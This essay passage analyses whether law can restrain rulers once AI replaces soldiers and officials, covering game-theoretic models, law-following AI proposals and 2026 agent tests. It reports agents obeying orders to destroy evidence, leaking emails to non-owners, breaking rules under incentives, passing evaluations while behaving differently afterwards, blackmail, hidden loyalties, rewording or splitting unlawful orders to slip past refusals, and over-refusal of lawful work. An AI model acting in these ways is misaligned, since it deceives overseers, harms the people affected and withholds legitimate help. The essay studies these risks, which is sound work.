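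People may also be more willing to break the limit on automation than to arrest the opposition. An officer who would never detain a member of parliament might accept a delivery of patrol robots without objection. If only one officer in ten refuses to help install them, the order to automate easily succeeds. Forethought thinks governments will have respectable reasons to automate, such as improving services or keeping up with a rival's army, and that warnings about coups will be easy to dismiss as speculative. By the time the ruler gives an order that half of the officers would refuse, their refusal may no longer matter.

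Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that more elaborate rules would solve the problem. If a law required the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs to approve every order to an AI army, he argues, those officials could agree to rule together. The law could instead require the personal approval of 51 per cent of voters, but he thinks this is unlikely ever to happen. He also notes that a would-be dictator has to succeed only once, so defenders of freedom have to succeed every time.

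The timing of the rules matters because, while rulers still need people, those people can insist on limits and enforce them. Forethought wants its proposed safeguards in place by the time AI can give real help to a coup, and says preparation has to start now. It admits that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to taking power, but thinks they are still worth having, partly because some would be hard for one person to undo. For example, a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI supplier on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share in decisions. Forethought also suspects that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so rules that prevent such opportunities could work even against someone able to break them.

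This is some reason to think that early rules could last, depending on the kind of rule. If a rule only limits the number of machines, the ruler can try to overturn it every year. A rule that gives other people control of part of the machinery is harder to reverse, because he first has to get that part back from them. Even then, the rule depends on those people being willing to keep control of their part.

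Laws also take time to pass. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models numerically how AI companies might gain power faster than governments can respond. It assumes a political delay of two and a half years, but its own examples took longer, with four years for the EU's data protection regulation and six, from the start of public pressure, for America's first major antitrust law. In the model, lobbying grows with the companies' power and weakens the laws that do pass. The post reports that OpenAI's lobbying grew sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, but one company's early growth is a weak basis for predicting years of influence, and the results depend heavily on such assumptions. The delay is realistic, though, and even a short one could matter if automation moves quickly.

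### Objections to the premises

The claim that AI will soon replace so much work is the easiest to doubt. Bullock and colleagues, who take AGI seriously, point out that organisations adopt new tools slowly. In one trial they describe, software identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. A ruler who bought thousands of robots might have similar trouble getting them to work together.

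Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short working note, lists "Not much" as one possible result of building AGI. In that case, bottlenecks would slow progress, competitors would soon catch up and governments would cope. Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, calls AGI concentrating the economy and breaking democratic institutions a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and freedom.

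These doubts make the danger less certain and perhaps less immediate. They weaken the model less, in which a ruler needs to automate only a fifth of the work, or a tenth if he chooses the tasks well. Nobody has established empirically whether real governments are closer to needing a fifth of their work automated or nearly all of it.

The argument is also weak in assuming that AI will obey rulers. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law, especially in armies and governments. Alexander accepts that AI may replace soldiers and workers, but suggests making AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. This would preserve something like the present safeguard, in which soldiers believe in democratic rule. He admits that it would also give machines ultimate control of the government, and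 that this change would be more final than relying on human soldiers. His suggestion shows that for law to fail, the wrong people would also have to decide what the machines are loyal to, and whether they would is partly a question of politics.

Developers might also fail to make AI loyal to anyone. Forethought considers a ruler who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear to obey him. The coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves, which would end the ruler's control but hardly restore the law.

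Bullock and colleagues also see the opposite danger. If AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than within government, people could use it to hide money, create false identities and organise in ways that officials cannot follow. The state would weaken, and a ruler might find his subjects harder to control than ever. This is a good objection to the idea that people will have no other way to resist. It is less reassuring about the law, because a state too weak to oppress anyone may also be too weak to enforce its courts' judgments against a powerful company.

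Some people may also keep their influence after they stop being necessary as workers. If a ruler could replace even his closest allies, as Forethought suggests, those allies have a strong reason to stop him before he can. A general who helps to automate the army, for example, makes himself dispensable. Forethought also argues that no leader can be sure who will be in a position to seize power, so all leaders have reason to support protections now. These incentives only help if people see the danger early enough and trust one another to act on it. A general who expects his colleagues to go along with the ruler may decide it is safer to do the same.

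## The argument that law holds through coordination and legitimacy

Some legal scholars and political scientists think that law binds the powerful mainly through people's expectations of what others will do. A general who expected his colleagues to refuse an unlawful order would find it much safer to refuse too, and the ruler might never give the order. Others put more weight on legitimacy, the belief among officials or the public that a rule or ruler ought to be obeyed. On either view, a ruler who could crush any single judge or officer may still obey the law, because breaking it would turn many people against him at once.

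### Why courts are not the answer

Levinson thinks court enforcement, the usual explanation for why presidents keep to a constitution, leaves open why presidents obey the courts. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". Enforcement by another court cannot be the answer, because the same question would apply to that court.

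Early American history shows how weak courts can be. The Federalist Party lost the presidency and Congress in 1800 and tried to hold on to power through the judges it had appointed. Thomas Jefferson, the new president, complained that his opponents had "retired into the judiciary as a stronghold". His party repealed the law that had reorganised the courts, began impeaching Federalist judges, and frightened the Supreme Court into compliance.

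Levinson finds the same gap in Madison's solution of dividing power among institutions, because Madison never explained why the division would last. A majority that can ignore a right can presumably ignore the separation of powers too. An explanation has to account for entrenchment, meaning whatever makes a rule or institution hard to change or ignore. Long life alone is not evidence of entrenchment, since a rule can also last because almost everyone wants it, as laws against murder have for centuries.

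### How institutions become costly to abandon

Levinson collects several explanations from economics and political science for why law holds. The simplest is coordination. Drivers care much more about everyone keeping to the same side of the road than about which side it is, and people who disagree about policy can similarly gain from one accepted way to settle their disagreements. The losers of an election may accept the result because the alternative is civil war. Elections also give the whole public the same information at the same moment, so that if officials ignore the result, everyone knows when to rebel.

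Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time have a further reason for restraint. Democrats in power may leave Republican speech alone on the understanding that Republicans will do the same when their turn comes. This works only if the gains from cooperating are large, the terms are clear, both sides care enough about the future, and neither expects their dealings to end.

Once an institution is running, people invest in it. Political parties organise themselves around federalism or a particular voting system, and campaign groups spend years learning how to win in court. They would have to start again under a new system, so they defend the old one. Institutions can also create their own supporters. Pensioners protect Social Security, the American state pension, and people who have gained the right to vote do not vote to give it up. Over time, people get so used to an arrangement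 that they stop thinking of it as a choice.

Some of these mechanisms can entrench a ruler as easily as they can entrench limits on him. According to one account Levinson cites, James Michael Curley, a four-term mayor of Boston, used inflammatory speeches and harsh redistribution to drive his richer opponents out of the city, which left him with friendlier voters.

These mechanisms apply to policies as well as institutions, so Levinson has to explain why institutions might last longer. He imagines a university department too divided to agree on any appointment. Its members might still defer to an appointments committee, since each faction expects to win some of the time and the alternative is endless fighting. Similarly, a constitution covers thousands of future decisions, and nobody can be sure in advance who will lose most of them.

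The powerful also benefit from being limited, because a predictable government can encourage investment, organise an army, and gather the knowledge it needs to run a large society. Levinson thinks this helps explain why groups strong enough to rule by force have often accepted limits on themselves. They stop accepting limits when they would lose too much by doing so. In 1860, Southern politicians decided that they would lose less by leaving the Union than by staying in it and losing slavery.

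The written text of a constitution is only part of what constrains officials. Levinson quotes the constitutional scholar David Strauss, who observed that "the text matters most for the least important questions", such as how old a president must be. When the stakes are high, politicians and judges tend to read the text loosely. Levinson wrote in 2011 that a president might well defy the limits on suspending habeas corpus, but that nobody seriously feared he would cancel elections.

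Louis Michael Seidman, a constitutional lawyer who reviewed Levinson's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought it had shown why constitutions are unnecessary. If a Democratic president leaves office on time because he fears that Republicans would otherwise overstay too, that fear would restrain him with or without a constitution. Seidman also doubted that a text more than two centuries old was a good basis for coordination. He wrote that Americans often settle disputes around court decisions that have little to do with the text, such as the one that ended the 2000 presidential election.

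Seidman is right that fear of retaliation is much of the reason presidents leave office on time. But a president's rivals can retaliate for overstaying only if they agree on when he was supposed to leave. If each party had its own idea of how long a term lasts, each could honestly accuse the other of breaking the rule first. A constitution that sets a date, even an arbitrary one, allows the fear of retaliation to keep presidents from overstaying.

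### A ruler and two groups of citizens

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this problem and argued that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits. Such limits are self-enforcing, meaning that officials obey them without an outside enforcer because violations would leave the officials worse off. Citizens have to ensure that violations have this effect, and they face a coordination problem in doing so.

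The model has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler can respect both groups' rights or violate those of one or both. He needs the support of at least one group, so he falls only if both resist him.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the game. Each group has 10 a year if the ruler keeps the law, and holding office is worth 4 a year to him. If he seizes property from a group, it loses 4 and he gains 3, because some of the value is wasted. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. If both groups resist, the ruler loses office and gets nothing, and the groups keep their property. Suppose he takes only from group A.

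| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | Ruler 7, A 6, B 10 | Ruler 7, A 6, B 9 |
| **A resists** | Ruler 7, A 5, B 10 | Ruler 0, A 9, B 9 |

B does better by not resisting, whatever A does, because it has lost nothing and resisting costs 1. A knows this and does not resist either, since resisting alone would leave it with 5 instead of 6. The ruler therefore gets 7 instead of 4, even though the two groups together could have removed him.

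The outcome can change if the game repeats every year, with a new ruler whenever the old one falls. A can then make its future help depend on B's help now. If B stays out, A will never defend it, and the ruler will take 4 from B in every later year. Helping A costs B only 1, so B should help unless it values next year's income at less than a fifth of this year's. A ruler who expects both groups to reason like this gains nothing by breaking the law.

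That outcome is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. There are others. The ruler could take from A every year while B stays out, which suits B and leaves A unable to win alone. He could also take from both groups every year while each stays quiet because it expects the other to. The payoffs for each combination of choices are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from what people expect of one another.

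A constitution can change those expectations. If the ruler takes from both groups, and each considers only the current year, a group should resist when it sees more than a one in four chance that the other will join in. A ruler can keep that chance low by acting in ways that people interpret differently, such as calling a seizure an emergency tax. If a written rule bans any tax that parliament has not approved, both groups can see when he breaks it, and each knows that the other can see it too. Game theorists use the term "focal point" for a solution that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it.

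Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II had prosecuted leading Whigs and rewritten the charters of towns that elected them, with support from their Tory rivals. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well and gave many of their offices to Catholics and Protestant dissenters. Politicians from both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. He landed with a Dutch army, and James fled. Parliament then drew up a Declaration of Rights, which listed things a monarch could not do, such as raising money without its consent. The parties had allied before they agreed on this list, so it did not create their alliance, but it gave them clearer grounds for another.

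### Who carries out the punishment

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a more general version of the idea, which they first published in 2012. Their theory begins with ordinary citizens, who can punish a wrongdoer by refusing to deal with him or by damaging his reputation, whereas many theories of law begin with a government that can punish people.

Suppose a town's only miller gives one customer short weight. He will hardly notice if she alone takes her grain elsewhere, but he will notice if everyone does. The others will join her only if they also think he cheated, and they may disagree about what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast think the town needs a shared scheme for judging whether conduct deserves punishment, and an institution that can say what the scheme contains. If the town council announces a new standard weight, people will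 start punishing conduct they used to accept. The council can therefore make law even if it has no police.

Hadfield and Weingast's model predicts that this works only if the scheme is stable, open and clear, and applies to everyone. These conditions resemble Fuller's requirements for law, but Hadfield and Weingast justify them on the practical ground that people will not bother to punish someone under a rule that their neighbours cannot understand or that may change by tomorrow.

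Officials face the same difficulty as the miller's customers. According to Dragu and Polborn (2021), publicly known human rights laws can coordinate what administrators expect of each other when someone asks them to violate rights. This requires administrators to know roughly what the laws say, know that the others know, and so on. The share of officers who refuse was fixed in the previous section's refusal model. If Dragu and Polborn are right, publicising the law can raise that share without changing anyone's morals, because each officer becomes less afraid of refusing alone.

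*Guarding the Guardians* adds an economic model of why rulers share power. In the model, a ruler can credibly promise to protect people's rights only if power is more widely spread than he would later like, because more people will then defend the existing order against threats from inside and outside the ruling group. The number of defenders matters, regardless of their offices or qualities.

### Obedience out of duty

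None of the explanations so far requires anyone to believe that the law deserves obedience. Levinson doubts that a feeling of duty alone could make people obey. Lawmakers evidently doubt this too, since they back most ordinary laws with penalties. People with strong principles may also think something else matters more than obeying the law. Lincoln put saving the Union above the constitutional limits on his power, and many Americans still think he was right.

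Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replied that Levinson's otherwise compelling account leaves out political morality. He argued that people also feel a moral obligation to be governed by the community's judgment of the public good, an idea he traced to Aristotle, who influenced the framers of the US Constitution. A politician who loses a constitutional fight may therefore accept defeat partly because he thinks the community had the right to decide.

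Both accounts allow for mixed motives, so the dispute is mostly about how much each motive matters. This is hard to settle by watching politicians, because one who leaves office on time behaves the same whether he fears revenge or respects the voters. The two motives would lead to different behavior only if revenge became impossible.

Research on legitimacy has mostly studied ordinary people. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed residents of Chicago in 1984, and many of them again a year later, for his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Hadfield and Weingast cite it, along with a later book by Tyler and Yuen Huo, as evidence that people are more likely to comply with legal rules if they believe those rules treat them fairly. But interviews rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may think well of the law because they rarely get into trouble with it.

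Roadside experiments have tested whether respectful treatment by police causes people to trust them more. In Queensland, Australia, officers at some roadside breath tests followed a script that stressed respect and neutrality, and those drivers came away with a better opinion of the police. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers at the experimental sites reported less trust than other drivers. Both experiments used questionnaires that drivers filled in afterwards, so they are better evidence about attitudes than about obedience.

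None of this research studied generals or presidents. It is relevant to them only because rulers need other people's help, and people who think a law is legitimate may refuse to help break it. But an officer may carry out a president's unlawful orders because he believes the president has the right to rule.

### The same game with AI

The most damaging change advanced AI could make to the game is that resistance might no longer remove the ruler. If machines can protect him even when both groups resist together, each group only loses money by resisting, so neither should do it. The equilibrium in which he obeys the law then disappears. A clear constitution does not restore it, because a constitution only helps people act together, which would no longer remove him.

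This can happen even if the ruler is not completely safe. Suppose that both groups resist when he takes from both, but may now fail, and that a ruler who survives will never face resistance again. He then chooses between a certain 4 a year and a chance of 10 a year, so he will break the law if his chance of surviving is above 40 per cent. The groups, even if they consider only the current year, will resist if their chance of winning is above 25 per cent. If their chance is between 25 and 60 per cent, the ruler breaks the law and they resist anyway, so violence is likely.

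Levinson's mechanisms weaken for related reasons. A ruler who expects to win for good has no reason to keep a bargain for the sake of later ones. If AI systems can run his economy and army, he might also have less need to reassure investors or recruit willing officers by accepting limits on his power. In *Guarding the Guardians*, new technology that raises the returns on investment gives rulers a reason to share power, which leads to the rule of law. That result would be less likely to hold if the ruler owned the machines and made the investments himself.

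Duty is the only restraint in the game that does not depend on someone being able to hurt the ruler. When nobody can resist, taking from both groups gains him 6 a year, so he will obey the law only if his sense of duty outweighs that gain. Some rulers might have such a strong sense of duty, but every successor would need it too, and people without it would have a strong reason to seek the job.

Surveillance does less damage, at least at first. Suppose it raises the cost of resisting from 1 to 3, because the police can identify and punish everyone who takes part. If the ruler takes from both groups, a group that looks only at the current year now has to be 75 per cent sure that the other will join in, instead of 25 per cent. The lawful equilibrium still exists. When the ruler takes from A alone, B should still help if next year's income is worth at least 43 per cent of this year's. But people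 who know they are being watched hide what they think, which makes it harder for either group to be sure that the other will join in. The police could also arrest the few people who might have brought the groups together, long before any public protest.

Citizens could strengthen the lawful equilibrium by using AI tools to search contracts, budgets and court files for breaches that newspapers lack the staff to find, and to organise more easily. If these tools cut the cost of resisting to 0.5, each group would need only a one in eight chance of the other joining in for resistance to be worthwhile. The tools would help most while joint resistance could still succeed, because easier organising does not help groups that would lose even if they acted together.

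To act together, citizens must also know that others have recognized the breach. If a million citizens each learn from a private assistant that a decree is unlawful, none of them yet knows what the others have learned. They need something public, such as a court ruling or a published audit, that they all know the others have seen. It would be worse if the assistants gave different answers to different groups, perhaps because each was trained to please its users. One group might then see a breach where another saw an ordinary tax. If everyone relied on the same assistant, whoever controlled it could decide what counted as a breach.

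## The argument for AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

An officer who refuses an unlawful order takes a risk, because he cannot be sure that his colleagues will refuse too. A machine could refuse without weighing that risk, and every copy of it would make the same choice. If developers built AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, a ruler who replaced his police with them might find them harder to misuse than people. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, makes the fullest case for building agents this way.

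### Henchmen and law-followers

O'Keefe and colleagues consider future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. They call an agent loyal if it consistently follows its principal's instructions and acts for its principal's benefit. A law-following AI is loyal only within the law, while an AI henchman breaks the law whenever the gain to its principal outweighs the risk.

A competent AI henchman would avoid crimes that the police could easily trace, just as drug smugglers keep to the speed limit because they could lose the shipment in a traffic stop. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to Holmes's "bad man", except that it weighs the consequences for its principal rather than for itself. If the principal is a head of state with legal immunity, the henchman has little reason to obey the law.

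AI henchmen would have advantages over human accomplices. They would not betray their principals in exchange for a lighter sentence, and their owners could erase their memories. They might hide their crimes from their principals, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for such agents unless the law intervenes, since every legal limit on an agent reduces what it can do for its owner.

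Earlier scholars doubted that computers could follow the law because they assumed that programmers would have to translate each rule into code. Language models can read the rules directly, though not yet perfectly. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but the models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Models have since improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas its predecessor GPT-3.5 had earned at most a B in 2022.

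### An order to kill a candidate

*Law-Following AI* illustrates the danger with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in the polls, but would do much better against his running mate. One of her AI advisers can send her orders straight to the armed forces through a channel meant for crises when she cannot reach the defence secretary. She uses it to order a group of military hacking agents, Cyber SEAL Team Six, to kill Stephens in secret.

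The agents learn from his travel plans that he will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan on a self-driving bus. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. To hide their part in it, they send their messages through anonymous relays and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers.

The story alludes to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their exclusive constitutional powers. Lawyers dispute whether that immunity would cover an assassination order. The order would still be illegal, and a soldier would have a duty to disobey it. Palmer avoids that refusal in the story because she does not need a soldier, but law-following agents would also refuse the order.

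### A prison warden nobody can sue

In another example from the article, a prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a note in which the prison doctor tells the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, and by then the damage is done.

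In this example the state is immune from suit, but the prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute for violating his constitutional rights. The state will probably pay the damages, as states usually do for their officials.

Suppose an AI warden sends the same forged note. The statute allows suits only against a "person", and an AI system is not one. Because no official is liable, the state has no damages to cover. The prisoner cannot sue the pharmacist either, because the pharmacist honestly believed the note. The prisoner therefore has nobody to sue, although his injury and constitutional right are the same as before.

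A legislature could close this gap by letting people sue the government for what its AI henchmen do, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for the US federal government. But damages would not restore the prisoner's sight, and after a coup there might be no independent court to award them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to keep AI agents out of such jobs unless someone has shown that the agents reliably follow the law. They point out that the US armed forces and the FBI already turn away most convicted felons.

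### Why the law and not the developer's values

Developers already try to make AI systems do what their principals intend, which researchers call intent alignment. This does not protect against a principal with bad intentions. A developer could add moral limits of its own, but many users would object to its choices. After Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples in early 2024, critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics.

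O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law in a democracy has a better claim to limit what agents do. Elected legislatures make it, people broadly agree on where to find it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Companies and users could still give their agents very different values within those limits. The argument is much weaker under a dictator, whose decrees have no such backing, and a police force of law-following AI agents might enforce those decrees more reliably than people would.

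Governments could instead keep AI out of sensitive work. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule this out, but they think it would deprive citizens of better services and leave a country behind foreign rivals. Officials may also need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones.

### Checks before and after deployment

The article proposes several legal consequences that could apply once an unlawful agent is in use. Courts could hold developers or users liable for harm the agent causes, let people cancel contracts it tricked them into, and set aside official directives it issued. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an agent may hide what it has done, a company may not be able to pay, and governments have immunities that private defendants lack.

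They therefore want governments to test agents before using them in work such as policing, intelligence and prison administration, and to deploy only those that reach a minimum score. They are less sure about requiring this of private firms, because strict licensing could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. Firms might have to disclose only which laws they tell their agents to follow and how well the agents do so. Chips could also enforce the rule by running only agents that an official or private body had certified.

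A test of whether an AI system refuses unlawful orders is of little use if the ruler runs it. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress prohibit the executive from using AI in fields such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and prosecution unless Congress has approved the particular system by statute. The president would have to describe each system, its safeguards, who could use it and what changes the government could make to it. Congress could examine the system much as the Senate examines a nominee for high office, and could let its approval expire.

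Congress would approve a system with a list of permitted changes, so a president would need a new vote to retrain it to be more obedient. Officials who deliberately evaded the rule would face criminal penalties, but the president's own Justice Department would normally have to prosecute them. O'Keefe also admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, but thinks that automating the executive without closer congressional oversight would be disastrous.

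### Machines loyal to democracy

In October 2026, Scott Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that AI soldiers be loyal to democracy, an idea he calls "Kemalist AI". These soldiers would go further than obeying the law, and could refuse to serve a president who had manipulated it for his own purposes. This is the strongest version of the argument because it could work even after a ruler had taken control of the legislature and the courts.

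The name recalls Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's officers saw themselves as guardians of his principles, and they overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Their history shows the difficulty of relying on an army to defend democracy. The army has to decide when an elected government has stopped being democratic, and no one else has the force to overrule it. The Turkish generals eventually returned power to civilians, but AI systems with the same mission and a mistaken idea of democracy might not.

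O'Keefe and colleagues cite the forecast *AI 2027* for one way to limit this power, in which military AI stays out of a crisis when the law is truly unclear and leaves it to human soldiers. This would work only if enough human soldiers remained to affect the outcome, and it would help whichever side had more of them.

Alexander admits that his proposal would give machines ultimate control of the government, and he says their role might grow. If fair and honest AI systems controlled the army while corrupt politicians wrote the laws, voters might ask why the machines should not govern too. He imagines a constitutional amendment that would let an AI run for president. He is open to AI systems holding power if they served human interests, and he distinguishes this view from the belief that AI should replace humanity.

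Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered how long such an arrangement could last in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). Human institutions change as their members die and successors reinterpret the rules. An AI system could store an exact copy of its goals, check it for errors, and consult copies of the original system when new questions came up. They argued that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if it also had enough economic and military power to defend itself.

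AI systems that refused unlawful orders would make a constitution more than words on paper, but they would also make its mistakes as hard to remove as its protections. The US Constitution of 1789 required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and Americans abolished that rule after a civil war. AI systems that accepted lawful amendments would have allowed that change, but they would also have to accept a lawful amendment that ended elections. If the systems rejected some amendments, their designers would be deciding which parts of the constitution later generations could change.

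### Whose reading of the law

Even an agent that reliably follows the law needs a way to determine what the law requires. If it relied on its own judgment, it might act on a conclusion that no court would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues consider instead asking it to predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon, since neither makes an act legal. Predicting court decisions also gives little guidance on the many rules for the executive that are unlikely to come before a court.

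Presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through a Justice Department office. If AI agents had to accept them, President Palmer could have had a lawyer write that Senator Stephens was a lawful military target. If the agents could reject them, they could overrule an elected president on a question of law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which is better. They also worry that a single judge might change the law for every agent in the country at once, and suggest that panels of judges drawn at random should hear such cases.

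The question became practical when the US Department of Defense designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in March 2026. According to O'Keefe, the debate around the case includes what a contract allowing "any lawful use" of a model permits, and who decides.

A ruler could also change the law before giving the order. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had dozens of opponents and former allies killed without trial. On 3 July his cabinet, which had been able to make laws since the previous year, declared the killings legal. A law-following police force could have refused on 30 June, but a ruler who expected this would issue the decree first. Machines that put constitutional rights above ordinary statutes would be harder to get round, unless the ruler could also change the constitution. Kolt adds that AI agents that wrote or interpreted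 the law could shape the rules meant to restrain them.

Some abuses require no change in the law. O'Keefe conceded in 2026 that the law will always have gaps, that "clever AIs will be good at finding them", and that law-following AI cannot prevent this on its own. His example is a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find crimes. It might discover thousands of real offences, and a malicious government could have it investigate only political opponents. Each warrant might be valid, and defendants would struggle to prove that the government had singled them out.

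This concession weakens the proposal considerably, because rulers who want to keep power often prefer legal methods. To address this, O'Keefe proposes that Congress consider a system's general character as well as its obedience to rules. That brings back the moral judgment that he and his colleagues had hoped to replace with law.

### Passing the test without keeping the law

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts most of the legal side of the proposal. She notes that Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts already have legal duties without being legal persons, and that both need official approval before they start. She suggests that regulators could similarly approve AI agents and review them again after any major retraining.

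She is much less convinced by the engineering. The article argues that law is a more legitimate target for AI than moral values, but she says it gives no technical reason to think law is an easier one. An agent that followed only the letter of the law could look for the nearest permitted way to do the same harm. For example, if it were told not to imprison the opposition's leaders, it might cancel their travel documents and freeze their bank accounts. An agent that followed the spirit of the law would have to understand what each rule was for, which requires the contested moral judgments the proposal was meant to avoid.

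Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and differently afterwards. She cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, and others in which agents resorted to blackmail without being told to do harm. An agent could therefore pass a test before deployment without having learned to obey the law. A hidden loyalty, like the one Forethought feared a chief executive might plant, would be even harder to find, because its designer would know what the testers were looking for.

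Her remedies are tests that look for changes in behaviour between settings, training that makes lawfulness part of how a model sees itself, and monitoring after deployment. The monitors would also have to check how an agent reached its result. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out that an agent's final answer doesn't show whether it checked its authority to act or used only the data it needed. As of June 2026, the paper reported no known benchmark that tested this from start to finish, and it introduced one.

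Any remaining errors are more dangerous when the machines are identical. Suppose one model runs a whole police force and mistakes one unlawful order in ten for a lawful one. A ruler could word the same order in ten ways. If each wording had an independent one in ten chance of success, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one worked, and then every machine would obey. Human officers might also fall for a clever wording, but some would probably see through it and could warn the others. The machines would need a similar way to report repeated attempts to someone outside the ruler's control.

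### What developers tell their models

AI companies already publish rules for their models. In the February 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI tells its models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions. Anthropic asked its Claude models, in a 2023 set of rules it calls a constitution, to prefer the answers least associated with illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues take these rules as a sign that the companies think law-following AI is feasible, but could not say how well the models followed them.

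Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 forbids Claude to help any person or group gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or military force. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that attempts to seize power have always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the methods are fair, whether courts or elections can still check the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

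This is close to Alexander's proposal, because the model is meant to defend the conditions of democracy as well as the law. It also leaves a good deal of power with the company that writes and revises the document. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company acknowledges training some specialised models that do not fully fit it. An army would probably want a specialised model.

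### How models behave when the law gets in the way

Tests on AI agents in 2026 had mixed results. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) ran each model ten times through a scenario in which a chief executive told it to delete messages that incriminated him. Most of the models usually obeyed. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and xAI's Grok-4 refused half the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused, and Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities.

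Ten runs of one scenario are weak evidence of how often these models would break the law elsewhere, and developers have since released more capable ones. But the differences between models are too large to be chance. They suggest that refusal depends heavily on the developer's choices, which supports O'Keefe and colleagues' claim that lawfulness can be designed. They also mean that a ruler who wanted AI systems that obey unlawful orders could choose a different developer.

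In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as company purchasing chatbots. When the rule came with a stated penalty, a model could weigh the penalty against the benefits and decide that breaking the law was worth it, as Holmes's bad man would. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees each led to large failures across the models. Putting the rule in a model's instructions was not enough to prevent these failures, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would do better.

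Agents also break rules they have not looked up. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents would collect data from websites whose owners forbade it. Most did so when given neutral instructions, and refused only when the researchers put the site's rules into the prompt. Agents that often checked the rules were not consistently better at following them, and some refused jobs that were legal.

An AI agent that obeys the law must also know whose orders to follow. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. If police machines behaved this way, an outsider might be able to command them without first taking control of the government.

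None of these tests involved a government ordering a coup, and a model might recognise an assassination order more easily than a breach of purchasing rules. However, the agents did worst when a request looked harmless or came with a business reason. A careful ruler would disguise unlawful orders in the same ways, perhaps by dividing the work so that one agent found a bus's route and another tested its steering.

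### When refusing does harm

An agent that always kept the law would cause problems. According to the workshop proceedings, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Legislators may have written some rules assuming that officials would enforce them only occasionally. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

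Refusal on its own does not show good judgment. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Before the American Civil War, some northern juries would not convict people who had helped others escape from slavery, but law-following agents in their place would have enforced the law. Refusing a lawful order can also do harm, since an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire on a lawful target may leave the soldiers who depend on it exposed.

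Under an oppressive government, the same design could also weaken the public's ability to resist. If the ruler banned unauthorised meetings, law-following assistants would refuse to help people organise them, and the police machines would lawfully break them up. Citizens who had come to rely on those assistants would find it harder to act together than if they had never used them.

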